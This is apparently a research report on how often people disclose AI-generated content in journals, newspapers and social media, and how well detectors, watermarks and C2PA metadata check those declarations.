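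The ratio of 40 to 1 probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. Some journals collect the disclosure through the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see. Some researchers used AI only to polish their English and may reasonably think that this needs no statement. He and Bu's method can't distinguish these papers from ones with text written by AI. He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers may predate their journal's rule. But even if only a quarter of the AI-assisted papers needed a public disclosure, there would have been ten such papers for every one that contained a statement.

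Authors may also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector over submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23 per cent of the abstracts from 2024, compared with about 0.2 per cent before ChatGPT, so false positives can explain very little of the rise. Editors were substantially more likely to reject a paper before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. This may be because weaker papers contain more AI text, but an author who notices the pattern could well decide not to disclose AI use. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so the authors with AI use to disclose are often those who need help with the language.

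In late 2023, the journals in the same study banned reviewers from using generative AI. Detections in reviewers' comments fell from 46 to 34, then began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8 per cent of comments. Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than 50 per cent, but their counts give 26 per cent, and a difference of 12 between numbers this small could be chance. A ban is more demanding than a declaration rule, because people have to stop using AI to obey it. But reviewers work alone and, like uploaders, face the question of whether anyone would notice. The announcement of the ban may have had an effect, but for a few months at most.

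### Newspapers

Newspapers offer a comparison, since most of the writers had no public rule to follow. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It classified 9.1 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated. They read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and 193 of them (96.5 per cent) contained no disclosure of AI use.

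Few of those articles are likely to be false alarms. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but Jabarian and Imas found a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent in their own tests. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. A harder problem is that nearly 43 per cent of the flagged articles mixed human and AI text, and that group could include an article whose reporter only asked an AI tool to tighten a few paragraphs.

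Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under some conditions, and two prohibited it, so very few of the 193 authors who did not declare AI use clearly broke a published rule. Russell and colleagues also report that 94 per cent of publishers did not disclose AI use. That figure corresponds to the 188 newspapers without a policy that allows AI, so it describes company policies, not labels on articles.

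Readers are worse off when AI use goes undeclared, whether or not a rule required declaring it. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles flagged as AI-generated and 100 classified as human-written, and found at least one made-up or mistaken claim in 41 of the AI-flagged articles and 5 of the others.

### What a missing declaration can mean

People often quote the figures in these studies as if they were rates of lying, or at least of disobedience. The table lists the rule that applied to each sample and how the researchers identified the AI content.

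| Sample | Share without a declaration | Rule that applied | How researchers recognized AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok search results, June 2025 (Stanusch and colleagues) | 58%, then a reported 41% that is probably 59% | TikTok's own rule, for realistic content | Two people judged the images |
| Instagram search results, June 2025 (Stanusch and colleagues) | 10 of 13 posts | Meta's own rule, for realistic video and audio but not still images | Two people judged the images |
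| 354 automated TikTok accounts, 2025 (Stanusch and colleagues) | 55% | TikTok's own rule, for realistic content | The accounts posted almost only AI content |
| Misleading AI posts on six platforms, October 2025 (Science Feedback) | 83.5% | Platform rules on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram; none on X or LinkedIn | Fact-checkers judged the images |
| US political advertisements, to October 2026 (Rogelberg) | More than 70% | No federal law; state laws for some content in some states | Disclaimers, news reports, AdImpact and coders |
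| Scientific papers, early 2025 (He and Bu) | About 39 in 40 AI-assisted papers | A disclosure policy at about 70% of journals | Word statistics for groups of papers |
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 96.5% | A public AI policy at 14 of 200 newspapers | Pangram |

Apart from some of the political advertisements, none of the samples was covered by a law requiring uploaders to declare AI-generated content. The European samples were collected before the EU's requirement took effect in August 2026, and none of the researchers looked at Chinese or Indian platforms. The social media figures measure how people respond to a platform's own rule when the platform does little to enforce it. They may be a poor guide to what a law backed by fines would achieve.

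Every count also leaves out AI content that nobody recognized, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a platform has 1,000 AI posts and uploaders declared half of them. People who want to deceive pick more convincing clips, so coders who can't see the labels might recognize 80 per cent of the declared posts but only 50 per cent of the others. They would count 400 declared posts and 250 undeclared ones, and report that 38 per cent lacked a declaration when the true share was 50 per cent. The error grows as fakes improve, and the uploaders it misses are those with the most to hide. The study of automated accounts largely avoids this problem because it classified whole accounts instead of single videos, but it covers only people who openly post AI content all day.

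The 42 per cent figure includes posts that needed no declaration, which could make it too low. The automated accounts posted many animated animals and other scenes that nobody would mistake for real. Without these posts, the share that creators declared might be higher, or it might be lower if they tend to label the cartoons but not the fake news reports. Stanusch and colleagues don't report labels separately for realistic and unrealistic posts from these accounts.

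Researchers also can't tell a lie from a mistake by looking at the post. One TikTok video in the June 2025 search results showed what looked like a nuclear explosion. Its creator had published it on YouTube with a proper disclosure, and others then spread it, including on TikTok, as real footage from Iran. The TikTok post counts as undeclared AI content whether the person who reposted it wanted to frighten people or believed it was real. Russell and colleagues found an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that a person seemed to have written but that quoted an AI-generated statement, which the source had probably supplied. The reporter may not have known there was anything to disclose.

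A researcher can avoid the recognition problem by posting AI videos and checking whether the platform labels them, but this tests the platform, not other people's honesty. Following the same people over time is a better way to tell confusion from concealment. The 229 inconsistent creators on TikTok are the best evidence of this kind so far. Their posts show that many people who know how to declare still leave it out, but don't show why they do so on a particular post.

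### An older duty: paid posts by influencers

Unclear rules might explain much of the failure to declare AI-generated content. One way to check is to look at a legal duty to declare a simpler fact. European consumer law requires influencers who are paid to promote a product to tell viewers that the post is an advertisement, a principle that has long applied to newspapers, radio and television. Influencers know whether a company paid them, while someone who extended a photograph with generative fill may not know whether it counts as AI-generated.

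Influencers still often fail to disclose paid promotions, according to the European Commission and academic researchers cited by Annabell in *DSA Audits*. She argues that platform design is partly to blame. She gives no rate, so we can't tell whether influencers are more or less honest about money than creators are about AI. The finding does suggest that a clear legal duty is not enough by itself.

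Some influencers may fail to declare payment because they are unsure what counts. Most platforms use the word "paid" in their labels for sponsored posts, and Annabell points out that this obscures other rewards, such as gifts, trips and free products. An influencer who received a free hotel stay may decide that "paid partnership" doesn't describe it.

Deliberate concealment is common enough to have worried regulators, however. Before Romania's presidential election in November 2024, which the authorities later annulled, a campaign paid small TikTok influencers to ask their followers to describe an ideal president, while listing qualities associated with the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. Much of this content carried no notice that it was commercial. In December, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over its handling of such content. A notice of payment undermines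 this kind of message roughly as an AI label undermines a faked video, because the campaign was paying for the influencers' apparent sincerity.

A detector can estimate whether AI made a video, but no software can tell from the video whether a company paid the speaker. The auditors found that X could discover undisclosed paid posts only through user reports. They recommended that X add a label for commercial content, but X declined, pointing out that they had judged it compliant anyway.

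Those auditors were applying the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give users a way to declare commercial content and to show the declaration to viewers. Annabell compared their reports on eight platforms. Seven had a built-in tool for this, while X expected users to write a hashtag such as #ad. All eight passed. The auditors mostly checked that the tool existed and worked, and their samples were small or vaguely described. Only the LinkedIn audit stated a sample size, which was one video showing how to reach the tool.

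The Act doesn't require platforms to find influencers who fail to declare paid posts, so the auditors didn't need to estimate how many there were. Under the same Act, one measure large platforms can take against systemic risks is to give users an easy way to mark deepfakes. If auditors judge that measure as they judged the tools for paid posts, a platform could pass by asking on its upload screen whether content is AI-generated, even if most people answer falsely.

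## Detectors as a check on declarations

A platform can find some of the people who answer the upload question falsely by running a detector on posts without a declaration. Detectors are now very accurate on text written entirely by AI, but much less accurate on the realistic images and videos that most platform rules cover.

### From a score to a label

When a post's score passes the threshold, the platform may label the post, show it to fewer people or ask the uploader to declare it. The uploader can usually appeal.

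Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labelled a video if the creator hasn't specified whether they used AI and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, according to *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The creator gets a notice that stays in their dashboard until they update their answer. Creators who consistently fail to disclose may have their videos removed or lose their place in the programme that lets them earn money, according to YouTube's help page.

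YouTube's announcement describes automatic labels only for creators who leave the question about AI use unanswered. A creator who taps No at upload may never get one, so the detector will mostly label videos from people who skipped the question or didn't realize it applied to them. It does make concealment a little harder, because skipping the question no longer keeps the label off. A creator who wants to avoid the label has to make a false statement, and YouTube then has a record of it.

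YouTube's prominent label applies to photorealistic music videos but not to stylized or animated ones, which gives musicians who experiment with AI visuals a reason to avoid realism, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. In October 2026, YouTube also began labelling AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

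The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely classified these essays as AI, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and its low-confidence ones.

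### How accurate detectors are now

The strongest results are for text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Gemini also flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, but nobody can confirm who wrote them.

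Texts that mix human and AI work are harder to detect. In a smaller sample of texts where a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading models recognized the AI prose 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Some of those texts had been edited very lightly, with a median of 2 per cent of the words changed in one set. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 per cent of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after AI had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. Neither flagged any of the originals.

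Whether a flag on a lightly edited abstract is a mistake depends on the rule, because a detector estimates whether AI was involved, not whether the author used it in a way that they had to disclose. Detectors also differ in what they classify as AI. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classified as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram classified 108 of those as AI while GPTZero classified them as human.

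Image detectors do badly on images from generators they were not trained on. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and tested 15 published detectors on them. Most were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Ten of them passed more than 96 per cent of the real images but caught fewer than one in ten AI images. A platform using one of these would wrongly accuse few people, but it would also catch almost nobody who failed to declare an AI image.

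Retraining on a small part of the collection raised the accuracy of a detector design from 2020 from 53 to 85 per cent. The researchers' own design did best, at 88.5 per cent, but still flagged about one real image in ten as AI-generated. The training data therefore seem to matter more than the design. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, after testing 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images. The best method they tested was right 75 per cent of the time and the worst 37.5 per cent.

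A detector's accuracy can vary widely between generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9 per cent accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022. It was 72.1 per cent accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2 per cent on the older GPT-Image-1.5, so newer generators aren't always harder to detect, and a platform can't know in advance which ones its detector will do poorly on.

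These tests mostly use images straight from the generator. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many with claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialized detectors caught 28 per cent of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, catching 52 per cent and wrongly flagging 6 per cent, partly because they can use clues such as a caption that doesn't fit the event. Both kinds of tool may catch a smaller share of all the fakes in circulation, because the collection includes only images that somebody had already shown to involve AI.

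Detectors do worst on partly edited photographs. Yu and colleagues tested the 24 systems on 20 edited images and their originals, and for 17 of these pairs most of the systems accepted both versions as real. In one pair, the edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that somebody submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard, and none of the systems told the two versions apart. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) report in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that two commercial detectors fell from more than 91 per cent accuracy to about 55 per cent when only the edited area differed from the original photograph.

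But detection depends on the size of the edit. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) found that detectors trained on fully synthetic images reliably caught edits to medium and large areas. Uploaders are most likely to leave small edits undeclared, as the finance creator did with generative fill, so detectors help least with the edits that most need checking.

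Video detectors do worst on material like the fake Haifa clip. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 16,056 clips of wars, disasters and similar events from the first frames of real videos. They measured how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Seven established detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent on older test sets, but averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on the new clips.

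Ordinary sharing makes detection harder still. Models trained specifically to recognize AI video caught 46.0 per cent of the fakes on average, but only 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media. A clip that passes from TikTok to Facebook through several accounts may become that hard to detect without anyone trying to hide anything. Uploaders can also fool detectors on purpose. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had fooled all but one of the detectors it tried.

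### Why a flag means less when more people declare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, 200,000 of them AI-generated. It runs a detector on every upload that has no declaration. The detector catches 80 per cent of the AI-generated items it scans and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-made ones.

If uploaders declare 60 per cent of the AI items, 80,000 remain concealed, and the detector flags 64,000 of them. It also flags 8,000 of the 800,000 human-made items, so 89 per cent of its 72,000 flags are correct.

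If uploaders declare 95 per cent of AI items, only 10,000 remain concealed, and the detector flags 8,000 of them. It still flags 8,000 human-made items, because the number of those hasn't changed, so only half the flags are now correct. As more people declare honestly, a flag becomes weaker evidence that a particular uploader has lied.

A platform that automatically punished everyone it flagged would punish one innocent uploader for every eight concealers in the first case, and one for every concealer in the second. The real share of innocent people punished would probably be higher, because many of those who still conceal are deceivers, who choose convincing material. If the detector caught only 40 per cent of what concealers post, two thirds of the flags in the second case would be wrong.

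The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above.

| Detector | AI items caught | Human-made items flagged | Flags that are right, 60% declared | Flags that are right, 95% declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 1% | 89% | 50% |
| Text written entirely by AI: Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | More than 99% | 99% |
| Images from new generators: best retrained detector (Ding and colleagues) | 87% | 10% | 46% | 10% |
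| Images in circulation: Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 79% | 32% |
| Images in circulation: average of ten specialized detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 28% | 12% | 19% | 3% |

The photographs in the last two rows show wars, politics and other subjects that fakes often imitate, so holiday pictures might set off fewer false alarms. But that can't explain such a large difference between text and images. A flag on a fully AI-written article remains strong evidence even when nearly everybody else complies, while a flag on a news photograph is a reason to look more closely.

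A platform can respond to better compliance by raising its detector's threshold. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the share of AI items caught to 50 per cent, then at 95 per cent compliance the detector would flag 5,000 concealed items and 800 human-made ones, and 86 per cent of flags would be correct. However, it would miss 5,000 concealed items instead of 2,000, and deterring concealment would require a larger penalty because detection would be less likely.

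In 2026, after false claims that Benjamin Netanyahu had died in an Iranian missile strike, the Israeli prime minister posted a video of himself in a café. Users ran it through the detector Hive, which returned a 96.9 per cent probability of AI, and presented the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) explain in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, that the video was genuine and that a filter or light edit had apparently blurred its background. A score of 96.9 per cent sounds like odds of about thirty to one that a video is fake, but the actual odds also depend on what share of the videos people check are fake.

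### Creators who did nothing wrong

The NewsGuard auditors also tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic news photographs connected with the Iran war. The detectors classified them as AI-generated 13 per cent of the time, and individual detectors misclassified between zero and six of the 15. Sightengine misclassified none, but it detected only five of the 15 photographs that the auditors had altered with AI to change their meaning. With so few photographs, the percentages are only rough estimates.

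The auditors then used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds. Individual detectors classified between 27 and 93 per cent of the results as AI-generated. YouTube exempts colour adjustment and background blur from its declaration rule, so a photographer or filmmaker could follow the rule and still have a detector flag their work.

In China, an AI flag can be hard to disprove. Qian's *Prove You're Human* describes an illustrator known as Shuixing, whose commissioned work on Rednote received the notice "may contain AI". Neither the platform's software nor its human reviewers could settle the question. After making a bet with another illustrator, Shuixing drew live on camera on 29 October 2025 to show they could produce such work without AI. The accuser remained unconvinced even after Shuixing completed a full illustration.

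According to OCPL, the writers on Rednote and Weibo who complained of false flags had followed popular templates. Someone whose writing or drawing style resembles AI output will be flagged repeatedly, so later flags on the same account add little evidence to the first.

Some of the reported consequences go beyond a label. OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that Chinese detectors misclassified academic papers and personal videos. Some people faced academic penalties or lost access to digital services, and some altered their work in unnatural ways to avoid a flag. The summary is software-generated, so it is weaker evidence than Qian's account of a named case.

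Viewers make the same accusations without software. The comic artist David Revoy publishes time-lapse recordings of his drawing, but *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of comments calling his work AI. An official label would give such commenters something to cite.

An appeal helps only if an innocent person can supply evidence that a liar can't. Creators can appeal on YouTube just by answering No, which works as easily for liars as for honest creators. A live drawing session is hard to fake but takes hours.

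Adobe Stock, a marketplace for images, falls somewhere between the two. In the forum thread *Rejection due to not tagged as AI-generated* (2026), an experienced contributor who had often received this rejection recommended asking support for another review, explaining that the picture is a photograph and listing the editing tools. Most of that evidence is still the uploader's own claim. Another thread, *My image is not generative Ai but it's rejected* (2026), suggests resubmitting 3D artwork with a property release, a signed permission form, as proof of originality.

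Handing disputed cases to people doesn't solve the problem either. The reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study recognized only 52.9 per cent of the clips from commercial, closed-source generators as AI-made, and 40.7 per cent of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

### When detection and declaration help each other

A detector can increase declarations by making uploaders afraid of getting caught. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that Rednote, whose Chinese name is Xiaohongshu, said in February 2026 that it would restrict the reach of AI content that uploaders had not labelled. The announcement followed complaints about realistic Seedance videos impersonating public figures. Such a threat can persuade a creator who is tempted to lie to declare instead, even if the detector often fails, provided the creator doesn't know how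 often.

Declarations also reduce the number of items the detector has to scan, but only modestly. In the worked example, the platform skips only 190,000 of the million uploads even at 95 per cent compliance, because most uploads are human-made. Declarations save more work in reviewing flagged items. The detector would flag 168,000 items with no declarations, 72,000 at 60 per cent compliance and 16,000 at 95 per cent. If checking one flag takes ten minutes, the platform would need 3,500 full-time reviewers with no declarations and about 330 at 95 per cent compliance.

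Declared uploads could also supply training data for detectors. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that detectors fail on new generators mainly because they haven't been trained on those generators' output, and honest uploaders start posting that output as soon as a generator comes out. A platform that retrained its detector on declared posts could catch up faster, though those posts would come from people who weren't trying to fool anyone.

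When a platform adds missing labels and does little else, detection starts to replace declaration, because creators can leave the labelling to the software. On YouTube, an automatic label doesn't reduce a video's reach or earnings any more than a declared one does. A creator who keeps 92 per cent of a video's value under a label, the figure implied by the TikTok data on likes, gets 0.92 by declaring. If the detector finds 60 per cent of undeclared videos, staying silent brings an average of 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.95. Unless there is a penalty or viewers think less of people the platform has caught, anyone a label hurts does better by staying silent.

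Where detectors are accurate enough, a platform may not need uploaders to declare AI content. The music service Deezer detects and tags AI music itself, and was handling about 75,000 AI tracks a day in April 2026, Music Business Worldwide reports. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a platform could do the same for articles written entirely by AI, at about $27 per thousand documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For realistic pictures and video, however, a detector alone would miss much of the AI content that uploaders now willingly declare.

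False flags can also lead people to declare AI use falsely. The 3D artist in the Adobe thread had used no AI, but asked whether it would be easiest to label the work as AI-generated to get it accepted. If many people did this, a declaration would no longer be reliable evidence of AI use. Detectors can also make false denials more credible if a platform treats a "No" as verified whenever its detector finds nothing, as India's rules may allow.

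## Watermarks and file metadata as a check on declarations

If an AI tool marks each picture it generates, a platform can read the mark on upload and label the post, whatever the uploader declares. The mark comes from the company whose software made the picture, so the platform doesn't have to rely on a detector's estimate. Tax authorities have long used the same principle by collecting information about people's income from someone other than the taxpayer.

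### What Danish taxpayers left out

In Denmark, employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, while self-employed people mostly report their own takings. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, a random half of whom the tax authority thoroughly audited. People had understated the income that others reported for them by only about 0.3 per cent, but had left out roughly 40 per cent of the income that nobody else reported. Because third parties report about 95 per cent of Danish income, total evasion was only about 2 per cent.

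The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample a letter threatening an audit. The letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by others, where there was almost no evasion to deter. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that Denmark owes its low evasion more to reporting by others than to moral reluctance to cheat.

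The 40 per cent figure is probably too low, because auditors can't trace cash that left no record. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who have income to report themselves, but character alone can't easily explain why one rate is more than a hundred times the other.

A platform that asks uploaders whether they used AI relies on their word, as a tax authority does for income that only the taxpayer reports. A watermark or metadata added by the generating tool is separate evidence, like an employer's report of wages. A detector infers AI use from the content itself, more like an inspector estimating someone's income from the size of their house. When YouTube finds C2PA metadata showing that AI made a video, it adds a label that the creator can't remove, much as the Danish tax authority fills in reported wages on a person's tax return in advance.

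Watermarks and metadata differ from employers' wage reports in two ways that help liars. An employer sends its report straight to the tax authority, but a mark is part of a file that the uploader controls. Few Danes can find an employer who doesn't report wages, but an uploader can switch within minutes to a tool that doesn't mark its output.

### Who writes the marks and who can read them

The software that writes a C2PA record, called a *manifest*, signs it with a digital certificate and ties it to one file, so a platform can tell if somebody has altered the record or attached it to a different picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists image generators, Adobe's editing programs and some cameras among the tools that write manifests. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023. The specification is open, so any platform can read manifests.

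Some metadata is unsigned. Meta AI, for example, records the use of AI in the image file's Digital Source Type field, according to IPTC (2026), the press standards body that defines the field. Anyone with suitable editing software can fill in such a field, so it is weaker evidence than a signed manifest.

A valid signature authenticates only the record of a file's history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes that history from whether the content truthfully represents real events.

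Invisible watermarks are harder for outsiders to use because reading one requires the right detector. EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's overview of checking tools available in summer 2026, shows that most cover only their maker's products. Google's tool checks for SynthID, Meta's checks for its own Content Seal, and TikTok's covers tools from its parent company, ByteDance. OpenAI extended its use of SynthID from images to audio in July 2026, but its checking page reports only on files that OpenAI's tools processed.

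Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026. The detector covers four companies but doesn't allow bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A fact-checker can therefore use it on a suspicious picture, but a platform can't use it to screen every upload. OpenAI does let developers build its check into their own services.

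Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies large enough to fall under California's duty to offer a public checking tool for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. In August 2026 they found no dedicated tool at seven of them, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every image its own generator had made. Indicator reported fooling these detectors. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that state authorities can seek large civil penalties but private citizens can't sue, so a platform that wants a working tool has to wait for the state to act.

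According to OCPL, Chinese generators must write a hidden label into each file's metadata, containing the company's name or code, an identification number for the item and a statement that AI made it. App stores must check a generator's labelling documents before they list the app, so a company that ignored the duty would struggle to reach users. Platforms must then look for the label in uploads. The accompanying technical standard specifies details such as the width of a visible watermark, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much AI content platforms must find.

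### What is left after an ordinary repost

To test how uploading affects these marks, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten tools in September 2026 and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They downloaded the posts where possible and checked the copies. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived. The platforms probably weren't trying to hide anything, since re-encoding an upload may not preserve its metadata (*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, 2026).

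This loss matters little when someone first posts a file, because the platform can read the metadata before its own processing removes it, but it matters for every later copy. Even if the original of the fake Haifa video had contained a complete C2PA record, the copy on Facebook would probably have arrived without one.

Watermarks survive reposting better than metadata, but platforms may not be reading them. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, none of the four platforms names the SynthID watermark among the signals it checks, although Instagram's "industry-standard" signals may include it. TikTok and YouTube name C2PA metadata, which reposting usually destroys. If platforms also read SynthID, they could label many of the copies they now miss.

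Strong compression or heavy editing can make a SynthID watermark unreadable. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, which people often do before sharing a picture. China's hidden label is metadata, so it is lost as easily as any other metadata. People who want to deceive can also remove marks deliberately, and no mark in current use withstands every attempt.

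Declarations have usually been lost when a video is copied to another platform, but TikTok has partly solved this problem. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded files that TikTok had labelled automatically, the files contained a new C2PA record of the label. The other platforms mostly didn't add one. If TikTok does the same with labels that creators apply themselves, those declarations could follow the video to other platforms.

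### Testing what platforms do with marked files

In its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks to see how many the platforms would label. They labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content made with their own generators.

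For the second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

The journalists posted everything themselves, so these percentages measure how well platforms read marks, not how many ordinary users lie.

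IPTC's analysis of the second audit suggests that many of the failures occurred because platforms couldn't read the metadata some generators wrote. LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI, which both write C2PA manifests, but nothing from Meta, which used the older Digital Source Type field. Pinterest recognized content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google, which used a more complex version of the C2PA standard that Pinterest's software couldn't interpret. LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67 per cent because each missed one company's files, apparently about a third of the sample. Instagram seemed to read the older field but not C2PA. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would fix much of this without people having to change their behaviour.

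The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues used newer versions of the platforms' systems and a wider range of generators. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61 per cent).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
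| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because 17 files is a small sample and the two tests used different generators. Still, Instagram's jump is too large to be chance and suggests that the platform has begun reading C2PA metadata. Six of Instagram's 14 labels apparently appeared only in the post's description, where few viewers would see them.

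How often the platforms labelled files depended heavily on the kind of mark. They labelled 28 of 38 uploads that had a verifiable C2PA record. Files from two Chinese generators, Kling AI and HappyHorse, had a metadata tag reading "AIGC", and the platforms labelled only four of those 11 uploads. China's hidden label therefore loses much of its value once a file leaves the country, even if the metadata is intact. The platforms also labelled two of seven uploads from Luma, which had only a visible watermark. Those labels presumably came from a detector.

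When a creator posts the original file and answers No, the detection probability β depends mostly on how well the platform can read marks. The creator in the earlier model keeps 30 per cent of an item's value under a label. If Instagram catches 14 per cent of such posts, it needs a penalty of about 4.1 times the item's value to make declaring worthwhile. If it catches 82 per cent, a penalty of 0.09 times the value is enough. Most of that improvement in detection came from software that reads a standard file format, which costs much less than building a better detector. But it only affects creators whose tools mark their output, and a creator who learns how the check works can switch to one that doesn't.

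Automatic labels are already common. In a sample of 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, creators had applied 37 per cent of the AI labels on TikTok and 42 per cent of those on Instagram. In the TikTok search results from June 2025, creators had applied all but one of the labels. The two samples differ, and the lower share doesn't show that creators have become less honest, since they have less reason to label a post that is labelled automatically.

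### Why a missing mark proves so little

A mark that a platform can verify is strong evidence that a particular tool processed the file. An ordinary photograph doesn't get an OpenAI signature by looking AI-generated, so unlike a detector's flag, a verified C2PA record stays reliable even if nearly everyone else has declared honestly.

A platform still needs to interpret any mark it finds. If a photographer uses ChatGPT to brighten a picture, the file may carry a mark even though YouTube's rule wouldn't require anyone to declare the picture. A mark can also show that a "No" on the upload screen was false, but not that the uploader knew it was false.

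The absence of a mark is far less informative, because the file may have lost its metadata in an earlier upload or come from a generator that adds no marks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking by commercial tools as limited but growing, and most common for images. Luma's files had no hidden mark in September 2026, when the EU's marking duty applied only to new systems. California's law does not cover tools with fewer than a million monthly users.

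Freely downloadable models leave a more lasting gap. An online service can mark a file before sending it to the user, but someone who runs a model on their own computer decides whether its output gets marked. A law can require companies to build in marking, but it is hard to enforce against someone who modifies the software at home. From 2027, California will put duties on platforms that host generative AI systems. This may make it harder to find models that don't mark their output, but it can't remove the copies people already have.

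These gaps don't affect all uploaders equally. Someone who doesn't know the rules will probably use a popular app and post the file unchanged, so marks are good at catching the unaware declarer. A tempted creator may not want to give up a favourite tool to avoid a label. A deceiver has the strongest reason to look for a tool without marks, so a missing mark is least informative for the posts where viewers most need to know whether AI was used.

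Evidence from real posts is consistent with this. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "war", "explosion" and "migrants", and three of them examined a sample of the results by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 had a platform label, counting any that creators had added. That is 33 per cent, compared with 61 per cent of the researchers' own fresh uploads, which they had not declared as AI-generated. Lost metadata, tools that don't mark their output and deliberate removal of marks could each explain part of the difference. With only 43 deepfakes the figure is rough, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing ones.

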